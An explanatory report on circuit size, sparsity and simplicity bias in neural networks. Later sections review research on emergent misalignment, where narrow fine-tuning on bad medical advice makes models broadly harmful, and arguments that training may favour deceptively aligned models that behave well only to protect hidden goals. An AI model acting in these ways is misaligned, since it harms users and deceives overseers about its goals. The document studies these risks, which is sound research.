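The third circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket, as a list of numbers does, or two, as a list of lists does after its last row.

The circuit uses two attention heads in sequence. In the first, a detector becomes active at every opening bracket. This head attends equally to all tokens so far, so it outputs the detector's average activation, which the model uses as its measure of nesting depth. The second head applies a threshold to this measure. By default, nearly all of its attention goes to a learned constant that contributes nothing. When the depth signal is strong enough, the head attends to the text instead and raises the logit of the double bracket.

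An average is an unreliable way to count because it depends on the length of the text. If the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, one bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, and so do two brackets among 40 tokens. A long nested list can therefore look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as the depth signal weakened. They could also make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

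The researchers saw the failure on long lists in the whole model, not just in the circuit, which is good evidence that the model uses an average to count. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they use an average too, but the researchers did not trace the mechanism in those models, and another way of counting could have the same weakness.

The diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because the researchers simplified it by hand. For example, they removed a later attention layer that amplified the depth signal, and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. The model had some redundancy even though it was trained to use few connections. The six channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

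### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

A search over switches can find circuits that the model does not use, just as Chang and Bergen used masks to find bigram subnetworks even in random networks. Drori tested this by searching for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The search found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

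Even on sensible tasks, the pruned circuit did not always work the same way as the full model. One head attended strongly to the person's name in the full model, but in the pruned circuit for pronouns it attended equally to every token. This worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive except at names. Other nodes responded to different things before and after pruning.

A circuit can also follow a different rule from the model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to the first person mentioned. Drori pruned a model on sentences in which the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost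 no probability, so they must have been using the wrong rule.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before the model computes the logits, explains part of the problem. Pruning removes most of what the layers write to the stream, and the rescaling then magnifies whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can decide the answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Drori also replaced pruned activations with zeros rather than averages because zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, a circuit for choosing a pronoun needed about 100 nodes.

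Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The pruning problem doesn't affect the failure on long lists, which occurred in an unpruned model. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain, because both sizes come from this kind of pruning.

### What single weights do

Another way to examine a sparse model is to change one weight at a time, leaving the rest intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could predict when a given weight matters, on any text and not just on one task.

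The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each predicting from the nearby tokens where the weight matters. To score a program, the researchers set the weight to zero everywhere except where the program predicted it mattered, and then only where the program predicted it mattered.

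Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the places the program predicts reduces the increase to 0.0001, the program has recovered 90% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else recovers 5%, the program has missed little. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.90. To pass, a program had to score at least 0.75 on average on ten samples of new text and select no more than half of all positions.

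| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Some of the gap may be due to measurement, since most single weights in the dense models have tiny effects, which are harder to tell from noise. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed.

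Examining the weights sometimes reveals more than examining the neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some matter mainly for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers. In the string-closing circuit, one weight stops the model from closing a string too early. No program could describe this weight from the current token alone, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Programs that could also look at the previous eight tokens raised its score from −0.98 to 0.83.

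Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no description that passes. The true share of weights with a simple role could be higher, because the programs test only nearby tokens and cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". But even a successful program describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases.

### The cost of sparsity

In models of a given total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because the same number of connections could be spread over more neurons. The trade-off between capability and circuit size therefore depends on how large a model researchers can train. Training for longer also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

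Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that current hardware is fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model's weights break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency. They also could not keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both the inefficiency and the limit on size as problems.

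OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models: finding more efficient training methods, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

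In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the weights of an existing model instead of training a new one. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. Each number passed from A to B becomes a new unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few. In tests on GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion weights, circuits made from these units needed fewer edges than circuits from competing methods. In most comparisons they replaced a single matrix, but the method also worked in GPT-2 small with all 48 matrices replaced, after some further training. The rewritten model computes nearly the same function as the original, so the lower edge counts come from the choice of units, as they did for Arora and colleagues.

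### Shrinking a circuit in an existing model

In *Circuit Condensation*, Sai Adith Senthil Kumar changes an existing model so that one chosen behaviour depends on fewer edges. The components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has only 2,041 edges in this study, far below Hanna and colleagues' 32,491, because all the heads in a layer count as a single receiver. The method repeats four steps:

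1. **Rank.** EAP-IG scores the remaining edges by importance.
2. **Prune.** The program cuts the lowest-scoring 30%. A cut edge carries its activation from a corrupted prompt from then on.
3. **Heal.** Training adjusts an adapter, a set of extra weights about 1% to 2% as large as the model, until the pruned network's predictions match the original model's. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. **Accept or restore.** The program tests the result on other prompts. It keeps the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts general text, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

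The healing step trains the adapter to match the original model's probabilities, including its mistakes. If the adapter were trained on the right answers instead, it could relearn the task through the remaining edges, and the result would reveal little about the original model.

Senthil Kumar applied the method to four behaviours in eight models with up to four billion weights. In 30 of 32 settings, the condensed circuits were smaller than the best circuits that published methods found in the unchanged models, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

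| Behaviour | Average reduction | Smallest circuit in any model | Largest circuit in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.7 times | 4 edges | 169 edges |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times | 125 edges | 1,054 edges |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 18.2 times | 3 edges | 404 edges |
| Completing code documentation | 2.7 times | 3 edges | 1,877 edges |

The number of edges needed for the same behaviour varied widely between models. All the smallest circuits were in Gemma 3 models and all the largest were in Qwen3-0.6B. Healing happened to improve the Gemma models' predictions on general text, so the perplexity limit rarely stopped the pruning in those models. Excluding them, the average reduction was 5.8-fold.

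In the two exceptions, condensation gave the larger circuit, with 1,877 edges compared with 798 for code documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, and 453 compared with 240 for agreement in GPT-2 small. The perplexity limit often ended the process early in both cases. Accuracy on code documentation typically stayed perfect until that point, so smaller circuits may well exist.

In a control experiment, the same loop ran without the adapter, so the weights could not change. The resulting circuits were larger in 29 of 32 settings, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search. Healing without pruning did not concentrate the behaviour. Gradual pruning mattered most for the smallest circuits. When the program removed all unwanted edges at once and then trained for longer, median accuracy for circuits of 16 edges or fewer was 3%, compared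 with 97% with the loop.

If a circuit is small, a computer can check every subset of its edges to see whether a smaller circuit would be enough, which is impossible for large circuits. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar ran this check on 19 circuits. Eleven had no smaller subset that worked, seven had one to three more edges than they needed, and one had 12 edges when 3 were enough.

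This test covers only the edges the loop kept, so a different set of edges could be smaller. Another method, which trained the switches and the adapter together, found no acceptable circuit in 20 of 32 settings, but in five settings it found a smaller circuit than the loop did. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it found a circuit with 5 edges, while the loop kept 58.

Edge counts also leave out the computation inside the heads and MLP blocks. In the four models that Senthil Kumar checked, the adapter made its largest changes in MLP blocks, so some of the complexity may have moved into those blocks. But accuracy fell to chance when the program cut every edge, so the adapter could not do the task by itself.

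### Does the small circuit describe the original model?

If a retrained model can perform a behaviour with few components, then a small circuit is enough for that behaviour. The circuit explains the original model only if the original works the same way, and retraining may have changed how the model works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which makes the attention in existing models sparser, treats such a change as part of the aim. It compared the important heads in GPT-2 before and after the extra training and found only partial overlap.

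Senthil Kumar offers evidence that condensed circuits still describe the original model. The circuits chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples. Their edges were already important before condensation, since a circuit found in the unchanged model typically contained all of them, compared with about 8% of a random set. Condensed circuits also helped to predict the original model's mistakes. Given one example that the original got wrong and one that it got right, the condensed circuit was less confident on the first 89% of the time. The figure was 65% for an equally small circuit from the unchanged model and 98% for the full-sized circuit from that model.

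These results concern outputs and locations more than the procedure. The best check on the procedure is the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, for which Wang and colleagues had already described the circuit. The condensed circuit has 24 attention heads, including 17 of the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It keeps all three name movers but drops the previous token heads and three of the eight backup name movers. An equally accurate circuit from the unchanged model has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26.

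Senthil Kumar then swapped the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which should change the answer if the model follows Wang and colleagues' procedure. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2 small. The condensed circuit is therefore easier to predict than the original. The result also suggests that condensation made the model rely more heavily on this signal.

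Adaptation also changed the rest of the model. With all edges restored, the adapted models had a median perplexity 9% higher on Wikipedia text, and their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

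## How circuit complexity shows in behaviour

Condensing a circuit changes how a model computes its answers but leaves most of them the same. The complexity of a learned solution should affect behaviour more when a simple rule and a complex one both fit the training data but give different answers on new inputs. Researchers have studied such cases in image classifiers, in language models that pick up a pattern from a prompt, and in models fine-tuned on narrow data. Most measured how simple the rule or the weights were and did not look for the circuit that carries out the rule.

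### Networks that use only half of an image

A shortcut is an easy feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data. A classifier could tell white swans from bears by colour alone, for example, and would fail only on polar bears. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure how strongly networks prefer such features. (Harshay Shah, the first author, is not the Rohin Shah who debated grokking with Pope.)

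Each image in one dataset joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four standard image classifiers on these images. Replacing the digit in each test image with a random one lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, but replacing the photograph with a random one had no effect. The networks could have learned the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

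This experiment does not show whether the networks relied on the digits because they were simpler or because they were slightly more dependable. Shah and colleagues therefore also trained networks on lists of numbers. One number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. For each of the other numbers, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Either kind of feature was enough for perfect accuracy, but the networks used only the simple one, even when the list had 249 banded features. In another version, the simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so using it alone gave at most 95% accuracy. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% when it was missing.

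A feature is simpler here if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The researchers counted these pieces only for the lists of numbers and treated the digits as the simple half of the images by analogy. They did not examine circuits, so the networks may have used few or many neurons to recognise the digits.

The result also holds for a newer architecture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained a small vision transformer on joined images of this kind. Its accuracy was 48% with random digits and 99.85% with random photographs. They measured simplicity by gradually blending one input into another, fitting a polynomial to the network's output along the way, and checking how much the polynomial relied on high powers. On ordinary photographs, networks whose polynomials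 relied less on high powers had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But adding a penalty on high powers when training on joined images left the transformer's reliance on the digits unchanged.

Networks use the photographs if training stops them from using the digits. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer network in repeated rounds. After each round, Yunis recorded the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix, restarted from new weights and removed the part of every update along the recorded directions. In the first round, swapping the digits of the two classes made nearly all the predictions wrong, and swapping the photographs changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photographs made more than 60% of the predictions wrong.

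The later networks used the photographs but made more errors on normal test images. Yunis explains that they turned to the photographs because the method had destroyed the signal from the digits. Muon, the training algorithm that spreads its updates over many directions, did not lead the network to use the photographs. In larger image classifiers, the method that had destroyed the digit signal gave no clear benefit. When Yunis tested groups of networks on a second set of images, groups trained with this method scored 30.4% and groups of ordinary networks scored 29.8%. Yunis measured simplicity by the strength of directions in the weight matrices, which is closer to the network's internals than a count of boundary pieces, but did not trace a circuit either.

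A feature is simple only compared with the alternatives. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes an experiment in which the digits were the complex feature and the shortcut was a two-by-two-pixel patch, red for 0 and green for 1 and 2. A two-layer network trained with Adam relied on the digits more than one trained with SGD did, and it generalised better when the experimenters switched the colours. Its predictions also differed more often from those of a linear model, which was the experiment's measure of complexity. The preference for shortcuts therefore depends partly on the training algorithm.

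### When a complex rule is worth its cost

Marty and colleagues use their two-part code to predict when a network will stop using a shortcut. A rule's total code length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, which is fixed, plus the number needed to describe the labels given the rule, which grows with the number of examples.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more, and the digit's colour indicates the right answer 75% of the time. Specifying each label takes 1 bit without any rule and about 0.81 bits if the colour is known. The digit's shape always gives the right answer, so the labels need no extra bits if the shape is known. If describing the colour rule takes 20 bits and describing the shape rule takes 2,000 (both made-up numbers), the totals for the rule and labels together are as follows.

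| Training examples | List every label | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 bits | 61 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 831 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 5,000 bits | 4,076 bits | 2,000 bits |

The shape rule starts to need the fewest total bits at about 2,440 examples. If colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the colour rule would need only 0.47 bits per label, and the shape rule would not need fewer bits in total until about 4,220 examples.

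If the colour were always right, adding the shape rule would never shorten the total description. This is true of the joined images, so the account predicts that extra data would not make a network use the photographs. The account is also consistent with the networks that reached only 95% accuracy. Their simple feature left only one example in ten undecided, so a banded feature would save only about 0.1 bits per example. A network could have enough data to learn the banded features by themselves but too little for the switch to shorten the total description.

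To test the account, Marty and colleagues estimated how complex each rule was. They trained networks on growing sets of images in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the early predictions were than those of the fully trained network. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained networks on images with competing features and recorded the dataset size at which the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

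That is a close match, though the method measures a rule's simplicity by how easily a network learns it, so some agreement is expected. But the researchers estimated each rule's complexity separately, so the dataset size at which one rule replaces another is a real prediction. They tested only small networks with two hidden layers and did not examine circuits. The networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other instead of switching at once.

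More training data can lead a network to learn a less reliable rule. In a second version of the task, red meant "5 or more" in half of the images and "less than 5" in the other half, so the colour was useless by itself. A column of pixels at the edge of the image showed which half the image belonged to, but a network had to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns to use it. The digit's shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the shape, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which predicted the training labels better. The complex rule is more fragile here because it stops working when the patterns change. A rule's complexity alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a network will work in new conditions.

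### Choosing a rule from the prompt

A transformer can also choose between a simple and a complex rule through in-context learning. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on sequences from two kinds of Markov chain. In an order-1 chain, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol, and in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose probabilities don't depend on the two earlier symbols, so a model could treat every sequence as order 3 without being strictly wrong.

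On new order-1 sequences, the trained transformers' predictions were closest to the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the current one. On order-3 sequences, their predictions were closest to the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the last three.

Deora and colleagues explain the result with Bayesian statistics. For a long sequence of T symbols, the evidence for each order is approximately

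log-likelihood of the best fit − ½ × (number of free probabilities) × ln T

With three symbols, for example, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalties are about 17 and 154, so the order-3 chain is preferred only if it fits much better, which it cannot do if the sequence is order 1. If the sequence is order 3, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the sequence length T, while the penalty grows only with log T, so the order-3 chain is preferred once the sequence is long enough. The penalty arises without being added to the training, because the order-3 family has to spread its probability over many more possible sequences, which leaves less for any particular simple one.

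A cleaner test used linear regression. Each prompt contained examples of a formula that used either all 20 inputs or only the first 10. With 15 examples of the shorter formula, formulas of both kinds fit the prompt perfectly, so a better fit cannot explain why the transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the formula with 10 inputs. In a third experiment, transformers also distinguished between a grammar and a more restricted version of it.

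Deora and colleagues then tried GPT-4, which they had not trained. Each prompt listed labelled strings of five to seven bits. In some prompts, the label matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. When GPT-4 had to label a string on which the two rules disagreed, it mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched the majority more often. This test used 50 prompts for each setting and only one pair of rules, and GPT-4 might favour the first bit because of its position.

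The preference depends on the training data. Transformers trained only on order-3 chains kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 sequences, even though a simpler rule would have been enough. The Bayesian explanation predicts this, because a model trained without simple sequences assigns them little prior probability. When order-1 sequences made up a larger share of the training data, the models had more difficulty learning the order-3 statistics. A model trained on orders 1 and 3 showed no clear preference for any rule on order-2 sequences. LSTMs, an older type of network, needed much more capacity than transformers to select the right order.

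In the main experiments, a simpler rule is one with fewer free parameters. The researchers hand-designed a two-layer transformer that can compute the necessary frequencies, but they did not determine which circuits the trained models use to choose between rules. A model might use a single circuit for both orders, or a separate circuit for each and a mechanism that selects between them. In the second case, a model that follows a simple rule would need more circuits than one that has learned only the complex rule.

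### Narrow training data and broad bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and their colleagues asked why the model learns the broad behaviour when the data requires only the narrow one.

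A chat model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not limit the bad behaviour to medical questions. With one bad example in six, the model still became broadly misaligned, and when the data was diluted enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Adding a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on other subjects worked, producing a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

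Soligo and Turner compared the narrow and general solutions in three set-ups. In the first, training could change only a single vector added to the residual stream. The second used small adapters, and the third used larger ones.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss on the medical training data | Lower for the general solution, even with each solution scaled to its best size |
| Norm of the added weights at that size | Typically smaller for the general solution |
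| Adding random noise to the added weights | Loss rises faster for the narrow solution |
| Removing the penalty and continuing to train | The narrow solution turns back into the general one |

The comparison resembles Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which training favours the circuit that produces the same output with less weight. By that measure, general bad behaviour is simpler than bad behaviour restricted to medicine. Training added the same number of components for both solutions, because each pair used the same kind of vector or adapter in the same layer. The researchers did not compare the circuits in the rest of the model that respond to these additions.

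Readers of the update questioned why the general solution should also have the lower loss. Behaving badly everywhere seems simpler, but a narrow solution that behaves badly only on medical questions should fit medical data just as well. The researchers suggested that the narrow solution has to detect whether a question is medical, and that rare mistakes in doing so add a lot to its loss. Suppose the general solution always gives the target token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow solution gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 in the other 5%, when it misses the medical context. Its average loss is 0.83, although it does better on almost every example.

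The reader was not convinced, because language models are good at recognising medical questions and the detector could be biased towards positive results. The researchers had not yet measured how the loss was distributed over tokens, which would test their explanation. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice in response to a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a model could reproduce it by learning something equally short. If so, the general solution may be simple partly because of how the researchers made the examples.

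Other work questions how broadly the general solution applies. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between each of 822 questions and the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Training data written as code produced about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice.

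Soligo and others had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets represent misalignment with nearly the same direction in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice in one model, where the two directions had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even increased its misalignment. The broad solution may therefore be broad only compared with the medical one, covering most requests for advice but not every subject and format. Li and colleagues did not compare solutions by norm or stability, so their findings limit how Soligo and Turner's result can be interpreted but do not contradict its measurements.

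Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closest to examining a circuit in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They identified a sparse set of weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and set them to zero before fine-tuning. The model could still learn the narrow behaviour, but the behaviour spread less. In most cases, removing weights identified with one kind of training data also reduced the spread from another, so emergent misalignment from different datasets seems to rely partly on the same weights. This test shows that the weights contribute to emergent misalignment, but they are not a circuit that could produce it by itself.

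Restricting which layers can change may also prevent the spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only the last three layers can preserve what a model learns in the training domain without causing unsafe behaviour in other domains. When all layers could change, the relation between behaviour inside and outside the training domain was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. The narrow solution may be hard to reach only when training can change the whole model.

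*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that broad misalignment appeared earlier in fine-tuning on reckless medical advice than on insecure code. The medical advice made all 12 models broadly misaligned, on average 39% of the way through, and stopping early enough to prevent this left much of the narrow task unlearned. With insecure code, only 28% of runs became broadly misaligned, on average 93% of the way through, and early stopping avoided the problem in 71% of cases. If the general solution were always the simplest and easiest to learn, broad misalignment should appear early with both datasets. The results fit the account based on distance better, because code questions have less in common with the questions that test for misalignment.

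All of these results depend on how researchers score misalignment, and a solution that looks general on a short list of questions may look less general on a longer one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall scores could behave very differently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but the apparent cure was largely due to differences in response length.

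### More reliable, or easier to predict?

None of these studies varied the size of a circuit and then measured how reliable the model was, but their results give a reason to doubt that small circuits make models more reliable. A network that classifies the joined images by the digit will fail on a truck with a 0 beside it, however many neurons it uses to read the digit, because the failure comes from the rule, which a smaller circuit would still follow.

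A small circuit can make it easier to find the rule. Gao and colleagues predicted the bracket-counting failure from such a circuit, although dense models failed in the same way. It is hard to predict a model's arithmetic mistakes from thousands of heuristic neurons. But such predictions do not always require a circuit. Shah and colleagues computed a small change to the pixels that misleads a network on most images, and 99.3% of the change fell on the digits. Someone who knew from the random-digit test that the network ignored the photographs could have predicted this.

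A circuit found on one set of prompts may not predict a model's behaviour on unusual inputs, because the model may use other components there. Reliability often matters on those inputs. To be useful for prediction, a circuit also has to be specific to the behaviour, and Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific. Small circuits can also make a model more vulnerable to damage. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, concentrated networks coped worse with the loss of random neurons.

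A direct test would compare models that are equally accurate on ordinary inputs but have circuits of different sizes. Condensation could produce such models. Researchers would use each circuit to predict which unusual inputs its model gets wrong, then run the model on those inputs. If models with smaller circuits made fewer mistakes, circuit size would matter for reliability. If they made just as many mistakes but the predictions were more accurate, small circuits would be useful mainly for deciding when not to trust the model.

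## Whether a preference for simplicity favours deceptive models

Researchers could separate the narrow and general solutions to the medical-advice task by asking the model about other subjects. Deceptive alignment is a harder case. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal (an outcome that the model selects its actions to bring about), for example by keeping training from changing that goal. A model with exactly the intended goal would behave the same way on every training example and have the same loss. Whether training produces the deceptive model or the intended one would then depend on inductive biases such as simplicity bias, which are tendencies that decide between solutions that fit the data equally well.

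### The argument from simple goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. Part of the argument concerns simplicity, and it has four premises:

1. Among models that fit the training data, training favours the simplest, meaning the one whose algorithm takes the least code to write down.
2. A capable model consists of a model of the world, a procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. The first two parts are about the same whatever the goal is.
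3. A model with almost any long-term goal can work out that it should behave well in training, so its goal need not be the intended one.
4. The simplest long-term goal takes less code than the intended goal, provided the intended goal is fairly complicated.

The simplest model that fits the data is therefore deceptive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the world model takes 1,000,000 bits and the procedure 10,000. If the intended goal takes 500 bits and the simplest long-term goal takes 20, the deceptive model is 480 bits shorter. The gap grows as the intended goal becomes more complicated.

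A model could also have the goal of doing whatever its trainers want, without containing a full description of what they want. Hubinger thinks this takes fewer bits than writing out the intended goal, but more than a goal such as collecting gold coins, because the model still has to identify exactly whose wishes count and where to find them.

Hubinger argues that the deceptive model keeps its advantage even though it also needs to infer what its trainers want, because it can do so from its world model whenever necessary. The result then exists only in the activations, so it adds computation without adding to the description of the weights.

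This argument assumes that training reaches the same simple solution whichever route it takes. Hubinger also considers the case where the route matters. Early in training, a model might have a rough short-term goal, such as getting the coins in the current episode. Refining that goal until it matches the intended one would take many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last. Extending it into a long-term goal might take one small change, after which the model would use all its information about what its trainers want to perform well. Like the account of training in stages, this version depends on which change lowers the loss soonest, so it does not need a preference for simplicity. But it assumes that such a small change is available, and Hubinger does not test that assumption.

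### The cost of extra reasoning

The deceptive model is at a disadvantage on speed. A model with the intended goal can begin working towards it at once, while a deceptive model first has to infer that pursuing its own goal requires behaving well for now. If training favoured fast computation strongly enough, it would favour the model with the intended goal.

Hubinger accepts this but doubts that it helps much, because he thinks a strong preference for speed would produce worse models. His evidence is double descent, a pattern in how test loss changes with network size. In language models trained on translation, test loss peaked at about the size at which the network could just fit its training data, and fell again in larger networks. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data would therefore mean choosing the one that generalises worst.

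That experiment varied the networks' width but not their depth, which is closer to what the speed argument concerns. Hubinger has acknowledged elsewhere that penalising depth might not have the same drawback. The experiment also measured the size of the whole network rather than the part that the final solution uses. These can differ greatly, as in the sparse parity networks, which generalised by relying on only a handful of their neurons. Training a small network can have quite different results from finding a small circuit inside a large one.

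### Would the smallest circuit be safe?

Some researchers have asked whether a preference for small or fast circuits could rule out deception. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano considered whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a part with a goal of its own. The intuitive argument against this is that removing the part should leave a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. However, the part might be so well disguised within the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove it. Christiano concluded that this possibility rules out most of the obvious strategies for proving that the smallest circuit has no such part.

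Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit could indeed be deceptive. The argument runs as follows:

1. For a sufficiently varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit that can do them all may be one that learns. On each task, it searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it.
2. The fastest search does not look for the fastest policy. It takes one that is easy to find, which is likely to be a simple one.
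3. If simple policies can be deceptive, the search may find a deceptive policy on at least one of the tasks.
4. Combining all the tasks into one large task gives a single problem whose smallest circuit sometimes behaves deceptively.

A penalty on the size of the outer circuit therefore need not carry over to the policies the circuit finds. However, this argument depends on its first three steps. One reader pointed out that the formal proof uses no property of deception and would work equally well for any other behaviour. It also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. According to this reader, the proof shows that two open problems are equivalent: whether a smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether a smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive.

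Another reader asked why the fastest program would search for a policy instead of having the best one for each task built in. Hubinger answered that a table of built-in policies grows with the number of problems, so a learning procedure eventually takes less space. The reader accepted that the smallest circuit and the fastest program can differ, but still expected good heuristics to be faster than learning. The parity circuits also differ in size and speed, so a strong penalty on depth would select the two-level lookup table, while a penalty on the number of gates would select an XOR circuit.

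In 2022 Hubinger still thought that a preference for small circuits might strike the right balance between speed and simplicity. By 2024 he had concluded that such preferences do not get rid of deceptive alignment, but he mentioned this in a comment without giving his reasons. Existing methods for training smaller circuits do not settle the question, because researchers have applied them to narrow behaviours such as closing a string, which need no long-term goal.

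### How large is the advantage?

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tried to estimate how much simplicity could matter. He distinguishes two measures of the simplicity of a model's algorithm, the length of a program that reproduces it (Hubinger's measure) and the number of parameters (weights) the network uses for it. He prefers the second because it does not depend on the choice of programming language, and because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other purposes, which could improve performance.

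His first estimate is of how many parameters a model needs to represent a goal. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. A model whose goal took only one parameter would save at most a millionth of its parameters.

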